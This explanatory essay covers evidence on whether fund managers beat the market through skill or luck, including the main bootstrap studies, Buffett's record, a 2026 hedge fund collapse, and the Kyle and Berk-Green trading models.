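For example, suppose a fund's remainders over four months are +2, −1, +1 and −2, which average zero. A random draw might pick +2 twice, then −1 and +1, which average +1, so the imaginary fund looks skilled. Ranking funds by t-statistic instead of alpha matters because a fund that takes large risks or has a short record can easily have an extreme alpha by chance.

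In a 2006 study in the *Journal of Finance*, Kosowski and colleagues applied the method to American share funds from 1975 to 2002. Among 1,788 funds with at least five years of data, they expected nine to show an alpha above 10% a year by luck, but 29 did. They concluded that a sizable minority of managers, mostly of growth funds, pick stocks well enough to more than cover their costs. Of the managers with a measured alpha above 7% a year, they estimated that half were skilled rather than lucky. The evidence was weaker after 1990, when many new funds opened.

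### Why Fama and French found less skill

Fama and Kenneth French applied the same basic idea to 3,156 funds from 1984 to 2006 and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The table compares the t-statistics of real funds with the average from 10,000 simulated histories in which no fund had any alpha. These figures adjust for market, size and value, but not for momentum.

| Position in the ranking | No-alpha world | Real funds, after fees | Real funds, before fees |
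|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

An alpha of zero after fees means that a manager has just enough skill to cover her costs. At nearly every rank, real funds did worse than funds in the imaginary histories, where every manager has exactly that much skill. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year for as long as they had been in the sample, but the fund at that rank did better in about 90% of the imaginary histories. Only the top 3% or so of real funds did about as well as their imaginary counterparts, and adjusting for momentum made even those real funds look slightly worse.

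Some managers in that top 3% were probably good enough to beat the market after fees. But an investor could not have told them apart from the lucky ones, and Fama and French estimated that the whole group would do about as well in the future as a cheap index fund.

The two studies differ partly because of how they drew the months. If many funds own the same technology shares, a good month for those shares lifts them all. Fama and French drew the same months for every fund, which preserves this connection, so some of their imaginary histories contained many lucky funds and others very few. Kosowski and colleagues drew months separately for each fund in their main test, which makes the number of lucky funds look more predictable than it is. A moderately high number of good records then seems impossible to explain by luck.

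Fama and French showed how much each difference matters by looking at the fund in the 95th percentile after fees, this time with momentum included:

| Test | Imaginary histories that the real funds beat |
|---|---|
| Kosowski and colleagues' original test, 1975–2002 | more than 99% |
| Same funds and years, same months drawn for every fund | 82% |
| Same years, with Fama and French's rules for including funds | 68% |
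| Fama and French's rules, 1984–2006 | 24% |

The rules for including funds matter because Kosowski and colleagues included only funds that had lasted five years, and funds that last tend to have done well. The largest drop comes from the change in the years studied. Fama and French suggest several possible reasons, including errors in the older data, many mediocre managers entering the industry, and skilled ones leaving for hedge funds. They call the stronger results from earlier years irrelevant for today's investors. But for judging how much managers differ in skill, it matters a good deal whether the best ones disappeared or moved to funds that the study does not cover.

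### A small spread and a lot of noise

Before fees, the best funds did better than luck would predict and the worst did worse. Fama and French estimated the spread of skill by simulating funds with true alphas drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, then widening the curve until the simulated results looked like the real ones. The best fit was a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, with a plausible range of 0.75% to 1.75%. With that spread, about one manager in six would have a true alpha above 1.25%, and about one in 43 would have one above 2.5%. Among the better managers of funds with more than $1 billion, the spread was about 0.75%.

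The average margin of error for a single fund's alpha was 3.4% a year, almost three times the spread in skill. If true alphas follow the bell curve, one can estimate a manager's true alpha by multiplying her measured alpha by

1.25² ÷ (1.25² + 3.4²) ≈ 0.12.

A manager who has beaten her benchmarks by 5% a year before fees has an expected true alpha of about 0.6%, while the average fund's fees were about 1.3%. Her clients should expect to trail the benchmark after fees, even though she is probably better than average.

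Researchers can measure the spread of skill across managers to within half a percentage point, but they cannot say which managers have it. If all managers were equally skilled, luck alone would make measured alphas vary by about 3.4% a year. Adding a 1.25% spread in skill raises this to about 3.6%. Nobody could detect this small a change from one fund, but it becomes visible across thousands of funds.

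The 1.25% describes what managers' skill earned after trading costs, not how much better some of them predict.

### Testing the tests

Harvey and Liu tried to settle the disagreement by running both methods on data where they knew the right answer. In some runs they removed all alpha from real funds' returns, and in others they gave a randomly chosen 5% of funds a true information ratio of 0.75. Then they checked whether each method could tell the two cases apart.

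Both methods did badly on the five years from 1984 to 1988. Kosowski and colleagues' method should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time when no fund had skill, but it did so between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time, depending on the part of the ranking. Fama and French's method usually missed skill when it was present. Set to allow false alarms 10% of the time, it detected the presence of skilled funds in at most 15% of the runs that contained them.

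The cause was mostly very young funds. Fama and French included funds with as few as eight months of returns. When they drew the same months for every fund, a young fund might get only a handful of them, and a few similar months can produce a very large t-statistic by chance. These flukes exaggerate the effect of luck, so the good records of skilled managers no longer stand out.

Harvey and Liu suggest either excluding funds with less than 60 months of data or dropping implausibly high t-statistics. With these changes, they find evidence of skill between that of the two earlier studies. The 15% figure comes from a short period with at most 186 funds, so it probably overstates how much Fama and French missed in a sample of thousands of funds over 23 years.

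British data tend to support the pessimists. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied both bootstrap methods to funds in the United Kingdom and found that the average manager could not beat the benchmark after fees under either. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat the distribution of results expected from luck alone under Kosowski and colleagues' method, and all of them failed under Fama and French's.

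### Counting the skilled funds

A bootstrap can show that some managers are skilled, but it does not directly estimate how many. Laurent Barras, Olivier Scaillet and Russ Wermers estimated the number from funds' p-values in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (2010). A fund's p-value is the chance that a fund with zero alpha would have a t-statistic at least as far from zero as its own. For funds whose true alpha is zero, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Funds with large positive or negative alphas mostly have p-values near 0, so nearly all funds with high p-values should have zero alpha.

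Suppose 300 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.6. Since 40% of the zero-alpha funds should land in that range, there must be about 300 ÷ 0.4 = 750 of them. By luck, 2.5% of those 750, or about 19 funds, will look significantly good at the usual 5% level. If 25 funds look that good, about six of them are probably skilled.

These invented numbers resemble the actual result. For 2,076 American funds from 1975 to 2006, Barras and his co-authors estimated that, after fees, 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha. The share with positive alpha had been about 14% in 1990.

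Angie Andrikogiannopoulou and Filippos Papakonstantinou replied in 2019 that the method misses real skill. In their simulations, it classified 65% of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2% a year as having none. To see why, suppose a fund has a true alpha of 2% and a standard error of 2%. Its t-statistic varies around 1, and it has about a 25% chance of a p-value above 0.6, compared with 40% for a fund with no alpha. The formula divides 25 by 40, so it counts about 63 of every 100 such funds as having zero alpha.

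Barras, Scaillet and Wermers replied that more data reduces the problem. When they extended the sample to 2018, the share of funds with 2% alphas that the method misclassified fell to 32%. But if Fama and French are right about the spread of alphas, most skilled managers have alphas well below 2%, which are even harder to detect. The 0.6% estimate is therefore better evidence that large, lasting alphas after fees had become rare than that hardly any managers had skill. The same weakness may explain why Barras et al. thought three quarters of funds covered their costs while Fama and French thought most did not, because in a noisy record a fund that loses 1% a year to fees looks much like one that breaks even.

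### Warren Buffett and the coin-flippers

Buffett is the usual counterexample to the claim that nobody can beat the market. At a 1984 conference at Columbia University, Jensen argued that if enough untalented analysts flip coins, some will get ten heads in a row. Buffett spoke at the same conference and published his reply as "The Superinvestors of Graham-and-Doddsville".

Warren Buffett began by accepting that luck alone can produce long winning records. He imagined 225 million Americans who each start with a dollar and bet everything they have on a coin flip every morning, with the losers dropping out and paying the winners. After ten days, about 220,000 people have won every time and have about $1,000 each. After twenty days, 215 people have more than a million dollars each. Some of them will credit their technique, but 225 million orangutans making the same bets would produce about as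 many winners by chance.

Buffett answered by asking where the winners come from. If 40 of the successful orangutans lived in the same zoo in Omaha, he said, one would want to know what the zookeeper fed them. He then presented nine successful investment records, including his own. These investors had all learned to buy shares that cost much less than the business was worth, either from Benjamin Graham, who taught at Columbia, or from his followers. Some had worked at Graham's small firm in the 1950s. Buffett said he had recognized them as good investors many years earlier, and that they mostly owned different shares.

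This answers the simplest coin-flipping argument well, since luck should not favor one teacher's students. The claim that the nine investors owned different shares also matters, because if they had all bought the same ones, they would have made only one lucky guess between them. But readers have only Buffett's word about how he chose the nine, and do not know how many of Graham's other followers did badly. A shared origin also points to a shared cause, which need not be good judgment about individual companies. Cheap shares as a group did well for much of this period, so the nine could have had good records by following the rule "buy cheap shares", even if none was better than the others at applying it.

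"Buffett's Alpha", a 2018 paper by Andrea Frazzini, David Kabiller and Pedersen, tested something close to this. From 1976 to early 2017, shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett's company, earned an average of 18.6% a year more than cash, with a volatility of 23.5%. Dividing the two gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.49 for the market as a whole. Against the market alone, the information ratio is about 0.64, which over 40 years gives a t-statistic of about 4.1. That would be overwhelming evidence of skill for a manager chosen in advance, but it only just reaches the bar for the best of 1,000 managers.

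The Sharpe ratio also shows that Buffett's returns were less smooth than his wealth suggests. Frazzini and his co-authors estimated that Berkshire invested about $1.70 for each dollar of its own money. Borrowing multiplies the average return and the volatility by the same factor, so it can make an investor much richer without improving the ratio.

They then compared Berkshire with more recently described factors, including the tendency of low-risk shares, and of shares in profitable and stable companies, to earn more than standard theory predicts. After this adjustment, Berkshire's alpha was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that Buffett's success was a reward for using borrowed money to buy cheap, safe, high-quality shares, not luck or magic. All three worked at AQR, which sells funds that use rules based on such factors, so they had a commercial interest in showing that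 rules can do what Buffett did. The result also doesn't show that Berkshire's alpha was zero, because any manager's alpha is hard to measure.

### Whether finding a factor first counts as skill

Buffett, like the imagined manager who discovered momentum in 1970, was buying these shares decades before anyone published the factors that now account for his returns. A client in 1980 could not have bought a cheap fund that followed the same rules. Her realistic alternative was the market index, which Buffett beat by a wide margin. By the standards of the time this was skill, and perhaps a more valuable kind than picking one good share after another.

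There are two reasons for caution. First, investors follow many styles, and one of them will turn out to have been the best of the past forty years whether or not its followers had good reasons for it. Second, someone who adopts one approach when young and sticks to it has, in a sense, made a single large bet. Buffett can answer that he explained his reasons in advance and that they are sensible.

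The other reason is that the factors are also subject to the selection problem. Researchers have tried huge numbers of rules on the same historical data, so some must have worked by chance. Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu counted 316 published factors in 2016 and argued that a new one should need a t-statistic above 3. With enough factors, one could explain almost any record after the fact, even one produced by skill.

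Which factors to adjust for therefore depends on the question. One should use the modern factors to decide whether to hire a manager now, but for judging how much investors have differed in skill, it makes more sense to use only the factors people knew at the time.

### Two years of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, had one of the best short track records of recent years. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had never managed money professionally before starting the fund. In 2024 he published an essay of the same name, which argued that AI matching human abilities could arrive within years. The fund then bet on companies that would supply the equipment and power AI would need, such as makers of memory chips.

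We can follow a $100 investment through 2026 using The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness*, Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026), Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Reported return after fees | Value of $100 invested on January 1 |
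|---|---|---|
| End of May | +270% since January | $370 |
| End of June | +439% since January | $539 |
| End of July | −67% in July | about $178 |
| End of September | +88.5% since January | $188.50 |

An investor who joined in January had still nearly doubled her money by September, but one who joined on July 1 had lost 65% and would need a 186% gain to break even.

Press reports differ on the fund's launch date and size. Protos and The Business Times date the launch to 2024, Financial Express to early 2025. Most likely, Aschenbrenner founded the firm in 2024 and the fund took in much of its money early the next year, though none of the reports confirms this. Either way, the record was at most about two years old when the crash came.

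Reports of the fund's size before the crash range from about $20 billion in Protos to $45 billion in Financial Express. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B* gives $20 to $24 billion. Timing could account for part of the gap. The rise from $370 to $539 in June was a 46% gain, which would have turned $24 billion at the end of May into $35 billion a month later without any new money. The higher figure might also include investments made with borrowed money. A regulatory filing lists $13.7 billion at the end of March, but it omits private holdings and counts options at the value of the underlying shares. Options to sell shares made up about 62% of that total, and they cost far less than the shares themselves.

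Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* describes how the fund lost so much in July. At the start of the month, it owned $1.60 of shares for each dollar of its investors' money and had sold $1.00 of other shares short. Its holdings in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia fell by 55% to 65%, while some of the software and outsourcing companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%. If its holdings had fallen by 35% on average and the shares it had sold short had risen by 11%, the loss would have been 1.6 × 35 + 1.0 × 11 = 67%. Without borrowing or short-selling, the same fall in its holdings would have cost investors 35%.

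Losses also increase a fund's leverage. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own and $160 of shares. If the shares fall by a quarter, they are worth $120 and the fund has $60 left, so it now holds $2 of shares for each dollar of its own instead of $1.60. Its lenders demand more cash, and it has to sell shares when prices are low. Aschenbrenner compared the situation to a bank run, because traders who knew what his fund owned were selling the same shares. Late in July, his fund sold about $16 billion of shares in one transaction, most likely to the hedge fund Citadel, and paid off its debts.

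Neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence about his skill. Over two years, the expected t-statistic is only 1.4 even for a manager with an information ratio of 1. Most of the fund's many positions depended on the same idea about AI, so it had far fewer independent bets than positions. And people heard about this fund because its gains were so large, while other managers who bet everything on a different theme and were wrong stayed unknown.

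The crash doesn't show that he had no skill either, because predicting well and choosing how much to bet are different abilities. If a portfolio earns μ a year more than cash on average, with volatility σ, then borrowing to hold L dollars of it per dollar of capital makes money grow faster than cash by roughly Lμ − L²σ²/2 a year in the long run. Suppose a stock picker's portfolio earns 30% a year more than cash, with a volatility of 60%. Without borrowing, her money grows about 12% a year faster than cash. If she borrows to hold $1.67 of shares for every dollar of capital, the same predictions give her about the same long-run growth as cash.

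Berkshire used a similar amount of leverage for decades and survived. Between mid-1998 and early 2000 its shares fell 44% while the market rose by about a third, but much of its borrowed money came from insurance premiums it had collected and not yet paid out in claims, which no lender could suddenly demand back. Aschenbrenner thought forced selling was only part of his problem. He wrote to investors in November that even without it, July should have been a loss of more than 50%.

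His published forecasts may eventually be a better test of his judgment than the fund's returns. In the same letter he predicted that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, would automate 95% of the company's research work by November 2027, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could together earn more than $1 trillion in revenue that year. People can check predictions like these without working out how much he borrowed or when he sold, though a handful of forecasts about one industry would still be a small sample.

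## How competition between skilled traders removes their profits

Competition may be one reason Fama and French found such a small spread in skill, because a correct prediction is worth less when others have made the same one. Economists have studied this effect in simple models of trading, one of which shows exactly how much profit a skilled trader loses when equally skilled rivals arrive.

### Why prices cannot reveal everything

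An analyst who buys data, reads accounts and visits factories can recover the cost by trading only if prices are somewhat wrong. In 1980 the economists Grossman and Stiglitz turned this into an objection to the efficient-market hypothesis in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If prices already reflected everything anyone could learn, research would earn no return and everyone would stop doing it. Prices would then reflect nothing, and anyone who resumed research would profit, so neither situation can last.

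In their model, a risky share pays u = θ + ε. Anyone can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε. Traders who don't pay can still learn something about θ from the price, since a high price suggests that informed traders have good news. But the supply of shares also varies at random, so the price may be high only because few shares are on offer. This randomness hides part of what informed traders know, much as noise traders do in other models.

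As more people pay to learn θ, the price follows it more closely and there is less to gain from knowing it. People keep paying until an informed trader is no better off, after costs, than an uninformed one. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". At that point, the share of the variance in θ that the price fails to reveal is

(e^(2ac) − 1) ÷ n,

where a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. A high n means that research can answer most of the question. Suppose n is 1 and a × c is 0.05. The price then leaves out 10.5% of what informed traders know. If research becomes five times cheaper, it leaves out only 2%.

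The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because more noise makes research more profitable, which draws more people into it until the price is exactly as informative as it was before.

Mispricings should therefore be about large enough to pay for finding them. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to study a company properly, whatever its size. A fund that can invest $100 million in a large company recovers the cost from a mispricing of 0.2%. If it can invest only $2 million in a small company, it needs a mispricing of 10%. So fairly large mispricings of small companies can last even if every investor is sensible.

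If this is right, informed investors should beat the market before costs by roughly the cost of their research. The funds Jensen studied barely matched the market, and most funds that invest in large companies today trail it even before fees. Perhaps the informed traders mostly work outside these funds, or perhaps many people pay for research that isn't worth its price. Grossman and Stiglitz rule out the second explanation by assuming that everyone knows how much they will gain from research.

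Their model also barely covers skill, because all the traders start out identical and learn the same θ for the same cost. Real analysts differ in how much they need to spend to reach the same conclusion. If most need $200,000 and one gifted analyst needs $50,000, competition among the others keeps the profit before research costs near $200,000, and she keeps about $150,000 every year. A few people could make money this way for decades while everyone else roughly breaks even.

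The model also does not measure how much there is to know. Grossman and Stiglitz define θ as the best available information and treat ε as unknowable, but a new method or a new kind of data can let traders learn part of ε. A price that reveals 98% of θ could still leave out most of what a much better analyst would find.

### Kyle's model with one informed trader

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much a trader can earn from private knowledge when her own orders move the price. His simplest model has one round of trading and three kinds of participants:

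- An informed trader knows what the share will turn out to be worth, v. Everyone else expects p₀, and v typically differs from p₀ by σv, its standard deviation.
- Noise traders buy or sell a random number of shares, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σu.
- Market makers, the dealers who fill the orders, see only the total. They set the price at their best estimate of v given that total, so on average they break even.

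Suppose each share ordered raises the price by λ dollars. The informed trader has to order before she knows what the noise traders will do, but their orders average zero. If she orders x shares, she expects to pay p₀ + λx for each, so her expected profit is

x(v − p₀ − λx).

The informed trader makes little use of her knowledge if her order is small, but a very large order pushes the price all the way to v and leaves her no profit. Her best order is x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which on average moves the price halfway from p₀ to v. Her expected profit is then (v − p₀)²/(4λ), which averages σv²/(4λ) over the possible values of v.

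The value of λ depends on how much the market makers can infer from an order. They know that the informed trader orders β = 1/(2λ) shares for each dollar of mispricing, and the usual formula for predicting one bell-curve quantity from another gives

λ = βσv² ÷ (β²σv² + σu²).

Solving the two equations together gives λ = σv/(2σu), as Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 3*, derives for students at Stanford. Putting this into the profit formula gives

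expected profit = ½ × σv × σu.

For example, let σv be $2 and σu be 10,000 shares. An order for 1,000 shares then moves the price by 10 cents. If the share is worth $2 more than people expect, the informed trader buys 10,000 shares at an average of $1 less than they are worth and makes $10,000. Her average profit over all possible values of the share is also $10,000.

All $10,000 comes from the noise traders. If they traded twice as much, the informed trader could double her orders without becoming easier to detect, and would earn twice as much. The price would be just as accurate, because with one informed trader it reveals half of the variance in v, however much noise there is.

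### Ten traders who know the same thing

Now suppose n traders all know v. If the others order X shares in total, a trader who orders x expects to earn x(v − p₀ − λX − λx). They all face the same problem, so they all choose the same order, (v − p₀)/((n + 1)λ), and together they move the price n/(n + 1) of the way to v. Repeating the market makers' calculation gives λ = √n × σv ÷ ((n + 1)σu), and each informed trader's expected profit is

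σv × σu ÷ ((n + 1)√n).

With n = 1, this is Kyle's result. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (Gong and Liu, 2011) studies several informed traders over several rounds, and its final-round formulas match these. The table uses the same $2 and 10,000 shares as before.

| Informed traders | Profit of each | Profit of all together | Share of the variance in value that the price reveals |
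|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $4,714 | $9,428 | 67% |
| 10 | $575 | $5,750 | 91% |
| 100 | $20 | $1,980 | 99% |

With ten traders, each earns about one seventeenth of what the lone trader earned, although each knows as much as she did. If they could agree to trade as one person, each would earn $1,000. But any one trader can gain by ordering a little more than her share, because this worsens the price for all ten and the other nine bear most of the loss. When all ten do this, they are all worse off, and the noise traders lose less.

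Competition also speeds up trading. When there are many rounds, Kyle's lone trader spreads out her orders, and the price comes to reflect her knowledge at a steady rate until the end. A trader with rivals loses profit by waiting. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) found that informed traders who share the same knowledge reveal most of it very quickly, and reveal it at once if trading is continuous. This helps explain why some firms spend heavily to trade a fraction of a second faster.

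Traders lose profits because they know the same thing, and the number of traders alone would not cause the loss. Suppose the share's value depends on ten unrelated pieces of news of equal importance, and each of ten traders knows a different one. Each behaves like Kyle's lone trader because nobody else is trading on her piece. Together they earn the full $10,000, or $1,000 each, which is more than each would earn if all ten traders knew all ten pieces.

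### Whether few winners mean a shallow game

We know exactly how skilled the traders in Kyle's model are. This makes the model useful for checking the common argument that if hardly anyone can beat the market, there must be little room for skill.

If research costs each of the ten informed traders $600, they all lose money after costs, even though each knows exactly what the share is worth. A researcher who studied their returns as Jensen did would conclude that none was skilled enough to cover the cost of research.

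In a second market, a single trader knows one minor fact, which typically changes the share's value by 11.5 cents. She earns ½ × $0.115 × 10,000, or $575, the same as each of the ten traders in the first market, even though they know everything about the share's value and her fact accounts for only about 0.3% of its variance. The price reveals 91% of the variance in the first market and less than 0.2% in the second.

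If anyone can become informed, profits after costs are an even poorer guide to how much information the price reveals. In the example, the market supports one informed trader when research costs just under $10,000, ten when it costs $575 and a hundred when it costs about $20. The traders roughly break even in all three cases, but the share of the variance that the price reveals rises from 50% to 99%.

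Chess results have the same limitation, since ten equally good grandmasters playing each other will have the same average score as ten equally bad beginners playing each other.

But the model also limits what we can claim about hidden skill, because in it a trader with even a small advantage earns much more than her rivals. Suppose the ten traders know only the part of the news that accounts for 90% of the variance in value, and an eleventh knows all of it. Each of the ten now earns $408, while she earns $2,041, five times as much, because all eleven compete over the shared part and she has the rest to herself.

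Managers who knew even a little that their rivals did not would probably stand out, though luck might hide them for years. The shortage of clear winners among mutual funds is therefore some evidence that few managers were far ahead of the others, but we can learn very little from it about how far all of them were from the best possible performance.

### The paradox of skill

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar argument about baseball. In 1941 Ted Williams hit safely in more than 40% of his official turns at bat, and no player in the American or National League has done so over a full season since. Gould argued that hitters, pitchers and fielders had all improved together, which kept the average near 26%, while the gap between the best and worst regular players had narrowed.

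When the gap between players narrows, extreme results can almost disappear. Suppose players' batting averages vary around 26% with a standard deviation of 4 points. A 40% season is then 3.5 standard deviations above average, and about one player in 4,300 will have one. If the standard deviation falls to 2.8 points, the same season is five standard deviations above average, and only about one player in 3.5 million will have one.

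The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin applied this idea to fund managers and called it the paradox of skill. He argued that as competitors become better and more alike, luck accounts for more of the differences in their results.

Skill accounts for 12% of the variance in measured alphas, the same ratio (0.12) that converts a manager's measured alpha into her expected true alpha. If managers had once differed twice as much in skill, the share would have been 35%. Raising every manager's skill by the same amount would not change the share, because it does not depend on average skill.

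Luck would dominate investing even if no manager had any skill, so its dominance is not evidence that managers are highly skilled. Fund returns also cannot show whether investors as a group have improved, as a stopwatch can for runners, because by Sharpe's arithmetic the average active dollar earns the market return before costs however good investors become. Some economists do find that managers have improved, but that the industry's growth has canceled the benefit.

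To tell a shallow contest from a deep one between equals, one needs evidence other than the equals' results against each other.

| What to check | Deep contest between equals | Shallow contest |
|---|---|---|
| How old trading methods did | They made real profits once but no longer do | They never made real profits |
| How well prices predict company results | Clearly better than a simple rule | About as well as a simple rule |
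| How a trader with a new method or new data does | She can win by a wide margin | She gains little |
| How amateurs do against professionals | They lose steadily | They do about as well before costs |

None of these checks is decisive. For example, a market could be deep for human investors and still leave little room to outperform the best of them. But the first two checks can be done with public data, and researchers have done versions of both.

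### What happened to published trading rules

An anomaly is a pattern in share returns, such as momentum, that standard theories of risk do not explain. Once researchers publish an anomaly, anyone can trade on it. "Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" (2016), by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, uses this to test the effect of competition. It compares the returns on 97 published anomalies over three periods: the years covered by each original study, the years between the end of that study's data and its publication, and the years after publication.

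Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original study's sample and its publication than they were in the sample, and 58% lower after publication. A rule that earned 10% a year in the sample would thus have earned 7.4% and then 4.2%.

The middle period matters because few traders could have read the research yet. Part of the fall is probably due to data mining, the publication of rules that had worked only by luck. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on this effect. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the anomalies and traded on them. The remaining returns were higher for rules that relied on shares that are risky to hold or hard to trade. We would expect this from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, since arbitrage in those shares costs more.

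Researchers still dispute how much data mining explains. In 2020 Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang rebuilt 452 anomalies with less weight on the smallest companies, and 65% of them failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. The same year, Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann estimated that luck had inflated the returns of 156 published anomalies by only about 12%, too little to explain the later fall. These results are partly compatible, because a pattern that exists mainly among tiny companies can be real and still fail Hou and his co-authors' test. Few large investors could have earned much from such a pattern.

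A later study by Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann raises a more serious problem for the claim that publication causes the decline. They had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios for rules that seemed to predict returns. Outside the years used to find them, these rules kept about half of their original returns, and so did the published anomalies. Most of the computer's rules had never appeared in a journal. Perhaps traders found similar patterns for themselves, or cheaper trading made all of them easier to exploit, or chance had inflated both groups' original returns by about the same amount.

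However, Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller examined 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Researchers discovered most of these anomalies in American data, so the survival of the anomalies abroad suggests that many were not flukes, and that arbitrage removes them slowly, or not at all, where it is more difficult.

Whichever explanation is right, an investor today would earn little from the average published anomaly. Chen and Mihail Velikov estimated in 2023 that 204 anomalies would earn an average of 0.04% a month after publication, with modern trading technology and after trading costs. The strongest single anomalies earned about 0.1%, and several ways of combining many anomalies earned around 0.5%, before allowing for the effect of a large investor's own trades on prices.

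Anomalies are therefore fairly good evidence that earlier prices contained errors that almost nobody was exploiting. If even a third of the original returns came from mispricing, professional investors in the 1970s missed profits they could have made with public data and a simple rule. Some of the returns may instead have been a reward for risk, as Fama would argue, but publication would be less likely to shrink a reward for risk. Either way, the decline is evidence only about rules that people have found.

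### How well prices forecast company results

The second check needs a measure that does not depend on how traders perform against each other. In *The Impressive Markets Hypothesis*, Ezratty, Garvey and colleagues (2026) tested whether share prices predict companies' future earnings, using data on more than 3,000 American companies a year from 2004 to 2024.

For each company, they compared its book value (roughly what its accounts show it owns minus what it owes) with its market value. They used this ratio to predict the company's operating cash flow a year later, as a percentage of its assets. They adjusted for the company's current profitability, so the test measured what prices add to a forecast that anyone could make from the latest accounts. A one-standard-deviation difference in valuation raised the predicted figure from roughly 10% of assets to nearly 14%, according to Larry Swedroe's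 summary in Interactive Brokers' *The Impressive Markets Hypothesis* (2026).

The paper is a reply to Cliff Asness, a founder of AQR, who argued in 2024 that markets have become less efficient. Part of his evidence was that the valuation gap between the most expensive and the cheapest shares had become unusually wide. If pricing errors alone had widened the gap, a given difference in valuation should predict a smaller difference in cash flow when the gap is wide. Ezratty and his co-authors found no sign of this, and their estimate was slightly in the opposite direction but not statistically significant.

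This weakens Asness's argument without refuting it. A share's price depends on decades of future profits, but the test covers only the year ahead. Investors could be right that one company will do better than another next year and still pay far too much for it. Both sides also have a commercial interest. AQR sells strategies that buy cheap shares, which should do well if wide gaps are mistakes. Ezratty and his co-authors work at BlackRock, which sells index funds as well as active ones.

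The test shows that prices contain a good deal more information than the current accounts do. This counts against the idea that the market is shallow because nobody can predict anything. But some of that extra information takes little skill to know. For example, a company's accounts usually leave out most of the value of a famous brand, which every investor has heard of. The test also doesn't show how accurate the best possible forecast would be, so we can't say how close prices come to it.

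Ezratty and colleagues split cash flow into sales per dollar of assets and profit per dollar of sales. They found that, over the period, prices became better at predicting sales and worse at predicting profit margins. One likely reason is that funds began to buy new kinds of data, such as card payments, web traffic and phone locations, which mostly show how much customers spend. Swedroe reports that 12 of the 20 most popular data products of this kind in 2021 were clearly about revenue and only one was about costs.

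If that explanation is right, earlier prices contained errors about sales that investors could not see until they had the new data, and cheaper information made prices more accurate, as Grossman and Stiglitz's formula predicts. The best human traders of 2004 would also have had some headroom, though part of it came from a lack of data that cleverness could not have made up for.

The same comparison suggests there is still room for skill in forecasting costs. Ezratty and his co-authors call this a major opportunity for active managers, and think language models that read company filings and suppliers' reports may help. The first fund to forecast margins well might earn a great deal. But if ten funds buy the same data and reach the same conclusions, Kyle's model suggests that each will make only a small fraction of what one could have made alone.

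## How the growth of a fund turns skill into ordinary returns

Even a manager whose ideas nobody else has can stop beating the market, because good results attract more money than she can invest well. Berk and Green (2004) showed in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* that this could explain why successful funds rarely stay ahead. If they are right, a fund's return after fees is very weak evidence of its manager's skill.

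### Why size costs money

A manager's own orders move prices against her, as in Kyle's model, so a mispricing that earns a good return on $1 million may earn almost nothing on $100 million. She could spread the money over her fifty best ideas, but the fiftieth is probably not as good as the first.

A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can manage before its own trades use up its profits. Strategies that trade often or rely on shares of small companies usually have less capacity than those that hold shares of large companies for years.

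### Berk and Green's model

The model works as follows:

1. Managers differ in how well they can beat a benchmark, but at first nobody knows how good a particular manager is, including the manager herself.
2. The larger a fund gets, the more it costs to invest each extra dollar.
3. Every year, investors look at the fund's return and revise their opinion of the manager.
4. They add money to any fund they expect to beat its benchmark after fees, and take money out of any fund they expect to trail. They stop when they expect a net alpha of zero.

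For example, suppose a manager would earn a gross alpha of 6% on the first dollar she invests, every $100 million in the fund lowers this by one percentage point, and she charges 1%. If q is the size of the fund in hundreds of millions of dollars, then

net alpha = 6% − (q × 1%) − 1%.

This is zero when q is 5, so her clients gain nothing extra once the fund reaches $500 million.

| Fund size | Gross alpha | Net alpha | Earned from the market (gross alpha × size) | Fees |
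|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | 4% | $5 million | $1 million |
| $300 million | 3% | 2% | $9 million | $3 million |
| $500 million | 1% | 0% | $5 million | $5 million |
| $600 million | 0% | −1% | $0 | $6 million |

A second manager with the same costs and fee, but only 3% on the first dollar, reaches a net alpha of zero at $200 million. Both funds then have a gross alpha of 1% and a net alpha of zero, although the first manager's best ideas are twice as good. The difference in skill is visible only in the size of the funds. A manager with no skill cannot raise her net alpha to zero by shrinking the fund, because she charges 1% and has no gross alpha to offset it. In the model, all her clients leave and the fund closes.

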